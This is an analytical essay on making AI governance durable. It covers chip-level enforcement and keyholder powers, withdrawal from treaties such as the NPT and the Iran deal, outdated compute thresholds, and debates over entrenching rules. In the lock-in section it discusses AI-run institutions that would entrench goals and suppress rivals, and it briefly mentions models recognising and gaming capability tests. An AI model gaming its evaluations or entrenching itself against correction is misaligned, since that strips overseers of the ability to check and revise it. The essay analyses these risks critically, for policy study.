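The main objection to putting rules into machines is that whoever controls the keys or the updates controls the rules, and can use them against everyone at once. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules on these chips could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people use them.

Even if the keys are divided, as is usually proposed, the companies that design and make the chips could hide a way in. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Buyers can't patch a flaw in the silicon after delivery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip checks as severe and unsolved. A state that can make its own chips could also gradually leave the system by making chips without the controls.

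Designers can limit what keyholders can do with their keys. Chips could always permit small computations and approved uses, whatever the keyholders decide, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares to a bill of rights. Alternatively, chips could accept only changes that loosen the rules, so that nobody could add abusive restrictions later. But nobody could reliably fix a mistake in the permanent permissions, and if rules could only be loosened, nobody could tighten them in response to a newly discovered danger.

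Chips could instead report what they do without blocking anything. Keyholders would then have much less power to abuse, but the rule would again depend on someone being willing to act on the reports.

The other objection is that hardware and software would enforce a bad rule as strictly as a good one. A chip would block harmless medical research if a badly drafted rule required it, whereas an inspector could make an exception. A fixed limit on computation would also miss dangerous models once developers learned to train them with less. Defenders reply that signed updates can correct such errors within days, faster than most legislatures can act. But this requires the keyholders to agree that the rule is wrong, just as The DAO's investors got their money back only because enough people agreed to a correction.

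The Authority could build these lessons into its update process. Loosening a rule might take four of the five signatures and 30 days' public notice. Any two keyholders could pause a change once, for 14 days, but could not alter anything themselves. If the current rules expired during a dispute, three keyholders could extend them.

Parliament could repeal the licensing statute by an ordinary vote, but the chips would keep enforcing the old rules until four keyholders signed the change or the rules expired. If the rules expired, the chips would either run freely or shut down, depending on what their designers had chosen years before. A court could order keyholders within the country to sign. But if two of the keys were held abroad to protect them from the government, their holders could ignore such an order, and the elected parliament would need their permission to change the rules the chips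 enforced.

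## How can an international AI agreement survive a member that wants to leave?

A treaty that commits a government to limiting AI training gives its domestic limits some protection against repeal, since the government can't lawfully scrap them while the treaty binds it. But the protection is weak, because most treaties let members withdraw and no authority above the states can make them stay.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the default rules for leaving a treaty, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) applies them to AI. A state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other members consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but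 only if nobody foresaw the change, it removed an essential basis of the state's consent, and it radically transforms the state's remaining duties.

Governments' views of AI could change quickly, and Finke expects that omitting an exit clause would make states less likely to join an agreement and more likely to cheat on it.

### North Korea and the three-month rule

Almost every country belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state its reasons. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) show that the drafters copied the withdrawal clause from an earlier test-ban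 treaty and added the requirements to give reasons and notify the Council. The departing state judges for itself whether events are extraordinary, but the other members have three months to bargain with it or threaten it.

The notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) worked once. North Korea gave notice in 1993 but suspended it just before it took effect, after reaching an agreement with the United States. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. Its statement, in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, treated the 1993 notice as paused, with almost no time left to run. An AI treaty could close this loophole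 by requiring a member that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but they did not end the programme. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty never settled whether North Korea had left the treaty. Ford writes in the *Fletcher Forum* that the country's name plate ended up behind the chair's desk at treaty meetings.

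North Korea also declared itself free of the inspection agreement it had made under the NPT. But the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* lists an older agreement, from 1977, that covered two research facilities. Agreements of this type apply to particular equipment and material, so they can outlast a country's NPT membership. That made little practical difference in North Korea once the inspectors had gone, but it could matter more with a state that still wants to trade. In 2009 the Security Council urged suppliers to make permanent inspection a condition of nuclear sales, though Ford notes that the resolution was not binding. Chip exporters could similarly require monitoring for the life of a chip, whether or not the buyer's country stays in an AI treaty.

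### Sanctions that return by default

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted sanctions. The negotiators knew that Russia or China could veto any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so they made restoration the default. Any participant could report a significant breach, and the Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief (UN News, 2025). If no resolution passed, even because of a veto, the old sanctions returned automatically.

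France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in August 2025. According to the United Nations, only four of the Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force, which shows that even an automatic penalty depends on other states to apply it.

The snapback did not restore the deal either. Iran moved to suspend its latest agreement with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The three European countries had offered to extend the mechanism if Iran resumed talks and met its inspection duties. They could not wait long, because their power to use the snapback was due to expire that October, according to Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025). An expiry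 date can thus push states into using a threat they would rather keep in reserve.

The snapback of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal protected it only against Iran. The United States left in 2018 without a comparable penalty. An AI agreement between the United States and China would need to give each country something to lose by leaving, such as access to chips for China and rare minerals for the United States.

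### Closing the market to outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put countries outside it at a commercial disadvantage. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, unless the non-member showed that it followed the rules anyway. Each country that joined shrank the market open to non-members. After four years a member may leave on a year's notice, but Finke reports that none has done so.

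Trade limits were only part of the reason the chemicals agreement succeeded. Substitutes for the chemicals also turned out to be fairly cheap, and rich members helped poor ones pay for them. Advanced AI has no cheap substitute, so an AI agreement would have to rely more heavily on a trade ban.

### Three proposals, clause by clause

The fullest draft of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This nonprofit expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from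 American and Chinese inspectors.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches four institutions meant to make frontier AI safer without stopping it: national rules for frontier developers, an international agency that sets standards and checks compliance, a Secure Chips Agreement that denies advanced chips to countries outside the system, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies train frontier models. Finke assumes a cap on computing power and asks how it should end.

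| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | The US and China lead; members then have 120 days to register their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites | A few chip-producing allies build on existing export controls, in stages | Assumes that NATO members and China sign |
| Verification | On-site inspectors, each side's own intelligence, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country a year | A chip registry and remote monitoring, with data-centre audits later | Relies on methods proposed elsewhere |
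| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice; the state must remove or disable its large chip clusters | A state outside the system can't import advanced chips | 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| Response to breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes | No chip imports until the state complies | Mainly damage to the state's reputation |
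| Amendment | The US and China, by consensus | Members harmonise their standards gradually | After 5 years, members agree terms for loosening the cap, extend it by 2 years or end it |

The Montreal Protocol suggests a better rule for when a treaty should take effect. It required ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the listed chemicals. An AI treaty could similarly require its first members to hold a minimum share of the world's computing capacity, so that none of them would restrain itself while its main rivals carried on.

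Belfield thinks China would probably stay out, at least at first, because of its rivalry with the United States and its objections to American export controls. Scher and colleagues consider China indispensable, since a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Whether China joins affects which penalties can work. Withholding chips could discipline a country that has to import them, but not the United States, which controls much of the supply chain. It would also become less effective against China as the country learned to make its own.

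MIRI's draft agreement is weakest against its two most powerful members, the United States and China. A short-notice inspection needs the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of only those two countries, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no member of that convention has ever requested one, perhaps because accusing another country is awkward and a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. MIRI's draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services, and if one refused an inspection, the other could treat the refusal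 as a warning sign.

The same two governments could amend the agreement between themselves. Other members may suggest changes, but they would be bound by amendments they had never accepted, which gives them a reason to leave. AI companies would also need to persuade only two governments to get the limits raised. By contrast, amending the NPT requires a majority of all members, including every recognised nuclear power and every member of the IAEA's board, and it has never been amended. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries can tighten the timetable for phasing out chemicals already on the list, and the change binds every member. That seems a better model for computing limits, which will need frequent changes.

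### How quickly a departing state could pull ahead

Finke and MIRI choose different notice periods because they worry about different threats, and a single clause can't address both well. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke wants members to be able to leave within that time. Scher and colleagues at MIRI worry about the departing member, and want a year to make sure that it can't build anything dangerous after it leaves.

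Neither period would help much if the departing state kept its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 100,000 of them would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 11 days. The real delay would be longer because developing a new model also takes data, experiments and skilled people. But a state could do most of that preparation before it gave notice.

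This is why the draft makes a departing state give up its large clusters. A government that wanted to race would probably refuse, just as North Korea ignored its three-month notice period. The duty would still be useful, because the other members could see within weeks whether the chips were moving, instead of waiting a year to learn the government's intentions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one of several alternatives to war, since countries that fear superintelligence might otherwise attack whoever seemed close to building it. But the draft's last resort is military force, and a threat to bomb data centres in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as switches that let each side shut down the other's chips, or placing the data centres in third countries that could seize them.

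Large computing sites are hard to hide. Belfield projects that by 2030 a frontier training run could draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain is also narrow. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and is giving off a lot of heat, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Members would need inspectors or trustworthy on-chip monitoring to tell the difference.

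Better algorithms will make visibility less useful. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 100 in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations, the most the draft allows, would then take fewer than 10²², too few to require reporting. The estimate may also be too low now that AI does part of the research. The council could lower the limits, but that takes consensus, so a member that wanted weaker rules could get them by withholding its agreement.

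To slow this erosion, Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods and chips. The chip restrictions would undermine the penalty Belfield relies on. Belfield argues that countries can't usefully stockpile advanced chips, because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months. If a treaty stopped chips from improving, a departing state's old ones would stay competitive for much longer.

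### Can such an agreement hold?

Sceptics argue that the incentives to leave are too strong. As josefely (2026) explains in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a country that slows down alone falls behind. Each side will therefore suspect the other of cheating and prepare to cheat too. Great powers also leave treaties that no longer suit them. In 2002 the United States withdrew from its treaty with Russia limiting missile defences, saying it needed protection from terrorists and hostile states.

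Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reply that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Whether they are right depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose a government scores mutual restraint at 3, a race between both sides at 1, and restraint while the other side races at 0. If it scores racing alone at 4, it does better by racing, whatever the other side does, and the sceptics are right. But a government that fears losing control of the AI it builds might score racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer restraint if it thought the other side was more likely than not to hold back too.

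On the second set of numbers, the two governments need enough evidence to get past one half, but they don't have to like or trust each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could make a pact work without trust. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter countries that never join. That is plausible while frontier training needs huge numbers of chips, but it becomes less so each year as algorithms improve.

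There is little sign yet that both governments see the payoffs this way. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda, but argued that they were unlikely to agree to slow it. The two leaders parted with warm words and a two-month extension of their trade truce, according to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026).

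The scores could also change after an agreement began. If one government's scientists thought they had learned to control superintelligence, racing alone would look much more attractive, and that government might leave even though the others had kept every promise. Finke's five-year term gives such a government a reason to stay, because it can hope to persuade the others to loosen the cap together. But developers would also know when the term ends and could have their chips and data ready by then, so the next race might begin during the agreement's last year.

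## When does protecting the rules do more harm than good?

Finke's proposed cap on AI training would come up for renegotiation after five years. Thomas Jefferson also wanted time limits, but on every law. In September 1789 he wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world it inherits but has no say over it after death.

### Jefferson, Madison and the 19-year law

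In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson used mortality tables to work out how long a law could rightly bind people. He calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and eight months. After about 19 years, then, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead, and enforcing it would be "an act of force, and not of right". He applied this reasoning to public debts, ordinary laws and constitutions.

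Jefferson thought the living needed more than the power to repeal laws they dislike, because majorities can't always get their way. Representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, and bribery corrupts them. In modern terms, he was worried that a captured legislature would keep a bad law.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He expected violent struggles over property as each expiry date approached, and possibly a period with no government. He also thought the dead leave benefits as well as burdens. The Revolutionary War debts, for example, had paid for independence, so later generations could fairly repay some of them. Madison saw no workable alternative to assuming that people consent to the laws they leave in place.

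The obstacles that make a law hard to repeal can also make it hard to renew. If a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, a faction that can block a vote can end the law by blocking its renewal. This happened to the US security rules for chemical plants. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the rules lapsed.

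The *Intergenerational Justice Review* published a set of articles on the dispute, and its *Editorial* (2017) reports that the contributors sided with Madison because they thought lasting constitutions served future generations. The case for making an AI statute last is weaker, because people have not built their property rights and political habits around it, and the technology it governs may be unrecognisable in five years, let alone 19.

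### Can a society tie itself to the mast?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenching even basic rights. In *A Rights-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (1993), he called entrenchment "a combination of self-assurance and mistrust". In his view, people who entrench a right are sure enough of their own wording to put it beyond ordinary revision, and they assume that any change later legislators want will probably be foolish or malicious.

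Waldron, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, adds that this is an odd attitude for people who believe in rights. We give people rights partly because we trust them to think responsibly about their own interests and other people's, and the same trust is a reason to let them vote on what the law should be. His objection is stronger for AI than for free speech or fair trials, because later citizens will almost certainly know more about AI than we do, even if they are no wiser about liberty.

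According to Dorf (2012), the conventional answer is that majorities sometimes panic, so a society should protect its basic values while it is calm. Theorists call this precommitment. The standard illustration, which the philosopher Jon Elster introduced in 1979, is Ulysses tied to the mast. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that Ulysses remains his own master because he knows his judgement will be worse when he hears the Sirens, and because his crew carry out only his exact orders.

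Waldron thinks neither is true of a country. A later majority that rejects an old rule usually just disagrees with it in good faith. Judges, unlike the crew, have to interpret vague principles for themselves. Real panics are short, so a compulsory delay would deal with them and leave the majority in charge.

Stephen Holmes defended precommitment on different grounds in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. A crowd can't decide anything until it has a procedure for deciding, and it can't get to other business if the procedure is always open to challenge. Some inherited rules therefore make self-government possible. Waldron replied that choosing a procedure isn't precommitment, because a procedure doesn't rule out any particular decision. Kis answered that some procedures produce better decisions than others, so even a calm and rational people has reason to bind itself to a good one.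 He added that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose members often disagree with voters and use their own judgement.

Kis makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but it supports protecting a way of making decisions, such as independent testing of AI models, and gives little support to protecting a particular licensing threshold.

Elster came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and noted that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. The conservatives who entrenched the upper house of New South Wales fit Seip's remark, since they were trying to bind a future Labor government.

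*Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) argues that both sides wrongly assume a commitment is real only if people impose it on themselves. If Rothwell is right, binding others isn't automatically illegitimate, and the case for it depends on what the rule protects. Hohnerlein takes that approach in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), and finds good reasons to entrench the democratic process and respect for individuals, but much weaker ones to entrench economic policy or cultural traditions. By that standard, there is a fair case for protecting the public's access to information about dangerous AI systems, which Rijpkema's self-correction view also supports, but almost none for protecting a number in a licensing rule.

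### A threshold that stops working

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months. Many of them will be ordinary by current standards.

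As training becomes more efficient, the threshold also misses more of the models it should catch. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists rates of improvement from threefold a year, the figure Scher and colleagues cite, to sixtyfold. To keep catching models with the same abilities, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall within two years to about 10²⁴ at the slowest rate, and to less than 3 × 10²¹ at the fastest. Eventually a dangerous model might need so little computation that nobody could monitor its training.

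Developers can also make a model more capable after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which might match an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ by reasoning for longer or attempting each problem many times. The EU, American and British thresholds that Ansari compares all ignore this extra computation. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari's paper on hardware.

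People who agree that the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models is out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. That would let more of the dangerous models through. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold, though this would also catch more harmless models.

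Suppose that the parliament behind the invented AI Licensing Authority had written a licensing threshold of 10²⁵ training operations into the statute, and had required a two-thirds vote to change it so that the industry couldn't easily weaken it. A few years later, the staff are busy licensing routine models, while a small company trains a more dangerous one with 10²⁴ operations and needs no licence. The commissioners see the problem but can't change the threshold. In a parliament of 300, 101 members can block a correction, compared with 150 if a simple majority were enough, so the company has fewer members to win over if it wants to stay exempt.

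EU law avoids this problem. Under Article 51, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The Commission can also change the computing threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, though it won't necessarily use that power. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities. Two months later, the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, although the rules for these models were to become enforceable in August.

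Fixing a compute threshold in a treaty would be even riskier. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set level of computation, and the levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests regularly adjusting the threshold to match models' tested capabilities. That seems sensible, though it depends on tests that models can't recognise and game.

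*Law Proofing the Future* goes further and argues for writing hardly any laws about particular technologies. It argues that general laws on fraud, negligence and contracts have outlasted many inventions, whereas specialised rules go out of date and agencies find them too laborious to revise. General laws work for a chatbot that defames someone, because a court can award damages, but the argument is much less convincing for a disaster that nobody could pay for.

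A rough calculation suggests how long protection might be worthwhile. Suppose a useful rule has a 15% chance each year of becoming harmful because the technology has changed. It then has a 52% chance of still being useful after four years, and 44% after five. If a harmful rule does as much damage as a useful one does good, protecting it beyond the fifth year can be expected to do more harm than good. If it does three times as much damage, that point comes before the end of the second year. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely differ between a rule that sets a threshold and one that requires accidents to be reported.

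### Rules that could last a million years

Regimes have always ended sooner or later because rulers died, neighbours invaded or soldiers rebelled. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. They assume AI that can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their argument has four premises:

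1. An institution could store its goals without loss. It could keep digital copies of AI systems that understand the goals in detail and ask them about cases the founders never considered.
2. AI systems could carry out those goals faithfully, replacing the officials and soldiers whose own wishes have undone past regimes.
3. The institution could stop its AI systems from gradually changing their goals. For a difficult decision it could start a fresh copy of the original system, or have many copies with different experiences vote.
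4. If most of the world's economic and military powers set the institution up, it could defend itself. It could watch for anyone building a rival, and keep spare copies in so many places that no local disaster would destroy them all.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this would be feasible but don't say it is likely.

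The first premise relies on ordinary computer engineering. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error at a given point, and the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong at that point about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%.

The second and third premises are less certain, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a goal. Keeping that goal stable may be even harder if the system has to keep learning. The institution could reduce this risk by forbidding new ideas and halting technological progress, but its people would have to live with the resulting stagnation. The fourth premise requires something close to a world government, but the United States and China can't currently agree on much smaller limits.

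Holden Karnofsky conceded in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it describes machines and institutions that don't exist. It also cites some evidence that weakens its argument. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they didn't age, so the death of rulers may explain less past change than one would expect.

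The argument matters for AI regulation even if a million-year regime is impossible. Someone who wants to protect safety rules might well ask for inspectors who never leave for industry jobs, perfect copies of the rules and enforcement that no minister can switch off. If the rules were badly chosen, or served a small group, these features would block the ways people have escaped bad rules before, such as resignations, leaks and neglect. Protecting a bad regime too well is worse than protecting good rules too weakly, because people can enact good rules again but may be unable to correct the bad regime.

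Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say some stability may be necessary to prevent others from locking in something worse. They suggest that an institution could resist all changes except those made in a few ways that people endorse, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect people's ability to revise the rules, though someone would still have to decide whose votes count.

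### When incumbents defend the order against their rivals

Governments have often turned powers meant to protect the constitutional order on opponents who threatened only their hold on office. In July 1798, with the United States close to war with France, the Federalist majority in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, Congress or the president. The act did not protect the vice president, Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition.

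Federalists defended the Sedition Act of 1798 by arguing that a young republic had to protect itself against subversion. Prosecutors used it mostly against supporters of Jefferson's party, including newspaper editors and Matthew Lyon, a Vermont congressman who won re-election from jail. Congress had set the act to expire on 3 March 1801, the last day of the presidential term. Jefferson won the election of 1800, an attempt to renew the act narrowly failed, and he pardoned the people convicted under it.

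In 2024 Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the Move Forward party, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election. The party had promised to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison, by amending it in parliament. The court held that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the system of government, and it banned the party's leaders from standing for office for ten years. Senators appointed by the former military government had approved most of the judges. The party's remaining members of parliament formed a new party within days, so the movement continued without the banned leaders.

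Courts can also misuse protective powers in ordinary cases. Waldron notes that between 1885 and 1930 American courts struck down about 150 laws on labour relations and working conditions, often in the name of freedom of contract. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) argue that American judges have seldom protected the democratic process except when it helped their ideological allies.

An AI regulator would have fewer ways to persecute anyone, but strong protection would still tempt it to misuse its money and powers. If parliament couldn't cut the AI Licensing Authority's levy or dismiss its commissioners, the commissioners might spend the money campaigning against a party that promised to abolish the Authority. They might also use an emergency order to stop a university project that was about to show that the Authority's tests didn't work. Parliament could forbid the Authority to campaign and require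 every emergency order to name a specific danger and lapse within weeks. These limits would sometimes hinder a commissioner who had a good reason to speak out or act.

### Designs that leave room for correction

| Design | How the Authority could use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed core, changeable detail | A two-thirds vote to repeal the duty to test dangerous models and publish the results; ordinary decisions for thresholds and methods | Whoever sets the details can make the core meaningless |
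| Slow but possible change | Two votes in parliament, a year apart | A mistake stays in force for a year after everyone has noticed it |
| Sunset with default renewal | A compulsory vote every five years; the law continues unless a majority ends it | Members may keep a bad law to avoid an argument |
| Scheduled review | A yearly report on the threshold by an independent panel | The Authority may ignore it, and lobbyists know when to come |
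| Easier tightening than loosening | Three of the five commissioners can tighten a rule; four must agree to loosen one | Mistaken restrictions pile up |

Germany's constitution gives some support to separating a core from the details. Hohnerlein notes that legislators amend its rules on federal and state powers every few years, while changes to basic rights have been rare and highly contested. The same amendment procedure applies to most of both sets of rules, so custom may matter as much as design. In an AI statute, parliament could stop officials from making the core meaningless by changing the details. It could apply the duty to test to any model with specified dangerous abilities, even one below the threshold. Companies and the Authority would then argue about which models have those abilities.

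A slow procedure suits the core much better than the details. Waldron's compulsory delay would give voters a year to notice that parliament was about to abolish the Authority. But if training methods improved at the fastest estimated rate, a threshold that was right when parliament first voted would be 60 times too high when the change took effect.

Default renewal guarantees the vote that Jefferson wanted, but unlike an ordinary sunset clause, it treats silence as agreement, in line with Madison's view of consent. The choice between the two should probably depend on what the law does. Expiry ended the Sedition Act, which a divided Congress might otherwise have kept, but it also ended security rules for chemical plants that almost the whole House supported. An emergency power to stop research could therefore be set to expire unless legislators vote to keep it, and a duty to report accidents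 could be set to continue unless they vote to end it. The wrong default could do serious harm in either case, since a deadlocked parliament could lose a power it needed or keep a duty that had become useless.

Jefferson later moved towards scheduled reviews. In an 1816 letter to Samuel Kercheval, he asked only that a constitution provide a "solemn opportunity" to revise it every 19 or 20 years, and said he did not favour frequent, untried changes. Tremmel's *Constitutions as non tyrannical contracts* likewise recommends reform commissions at fixed intervals. AI rules would need much shorter intervals. To prevent delays like the one over the EU's threshold, the statute could put the panel's recommended number into effect automatically if the Authority hadn't responded within 90 days. But that would let unelected experts make law whenever the commissioners were slow or divided.

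Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen helps when a missed danger would do far more damage than an unnecessary restriction. It also helps large developers that want strict licensing to keep out rivals, because adding a barrier takes three commissioners' votes and removing it takes four. The Authority could let three commissioners tighten a rule for one year and require a fourth to make the change permanent, but a justified restriction might then lapse because one commissioner had been won over. Some changes, such as replacing the computing threshold with a test of dangerous abilities, would loosen the rules for some developers and tighten them for others, so the commissioners would first have to agree on how to classify them.
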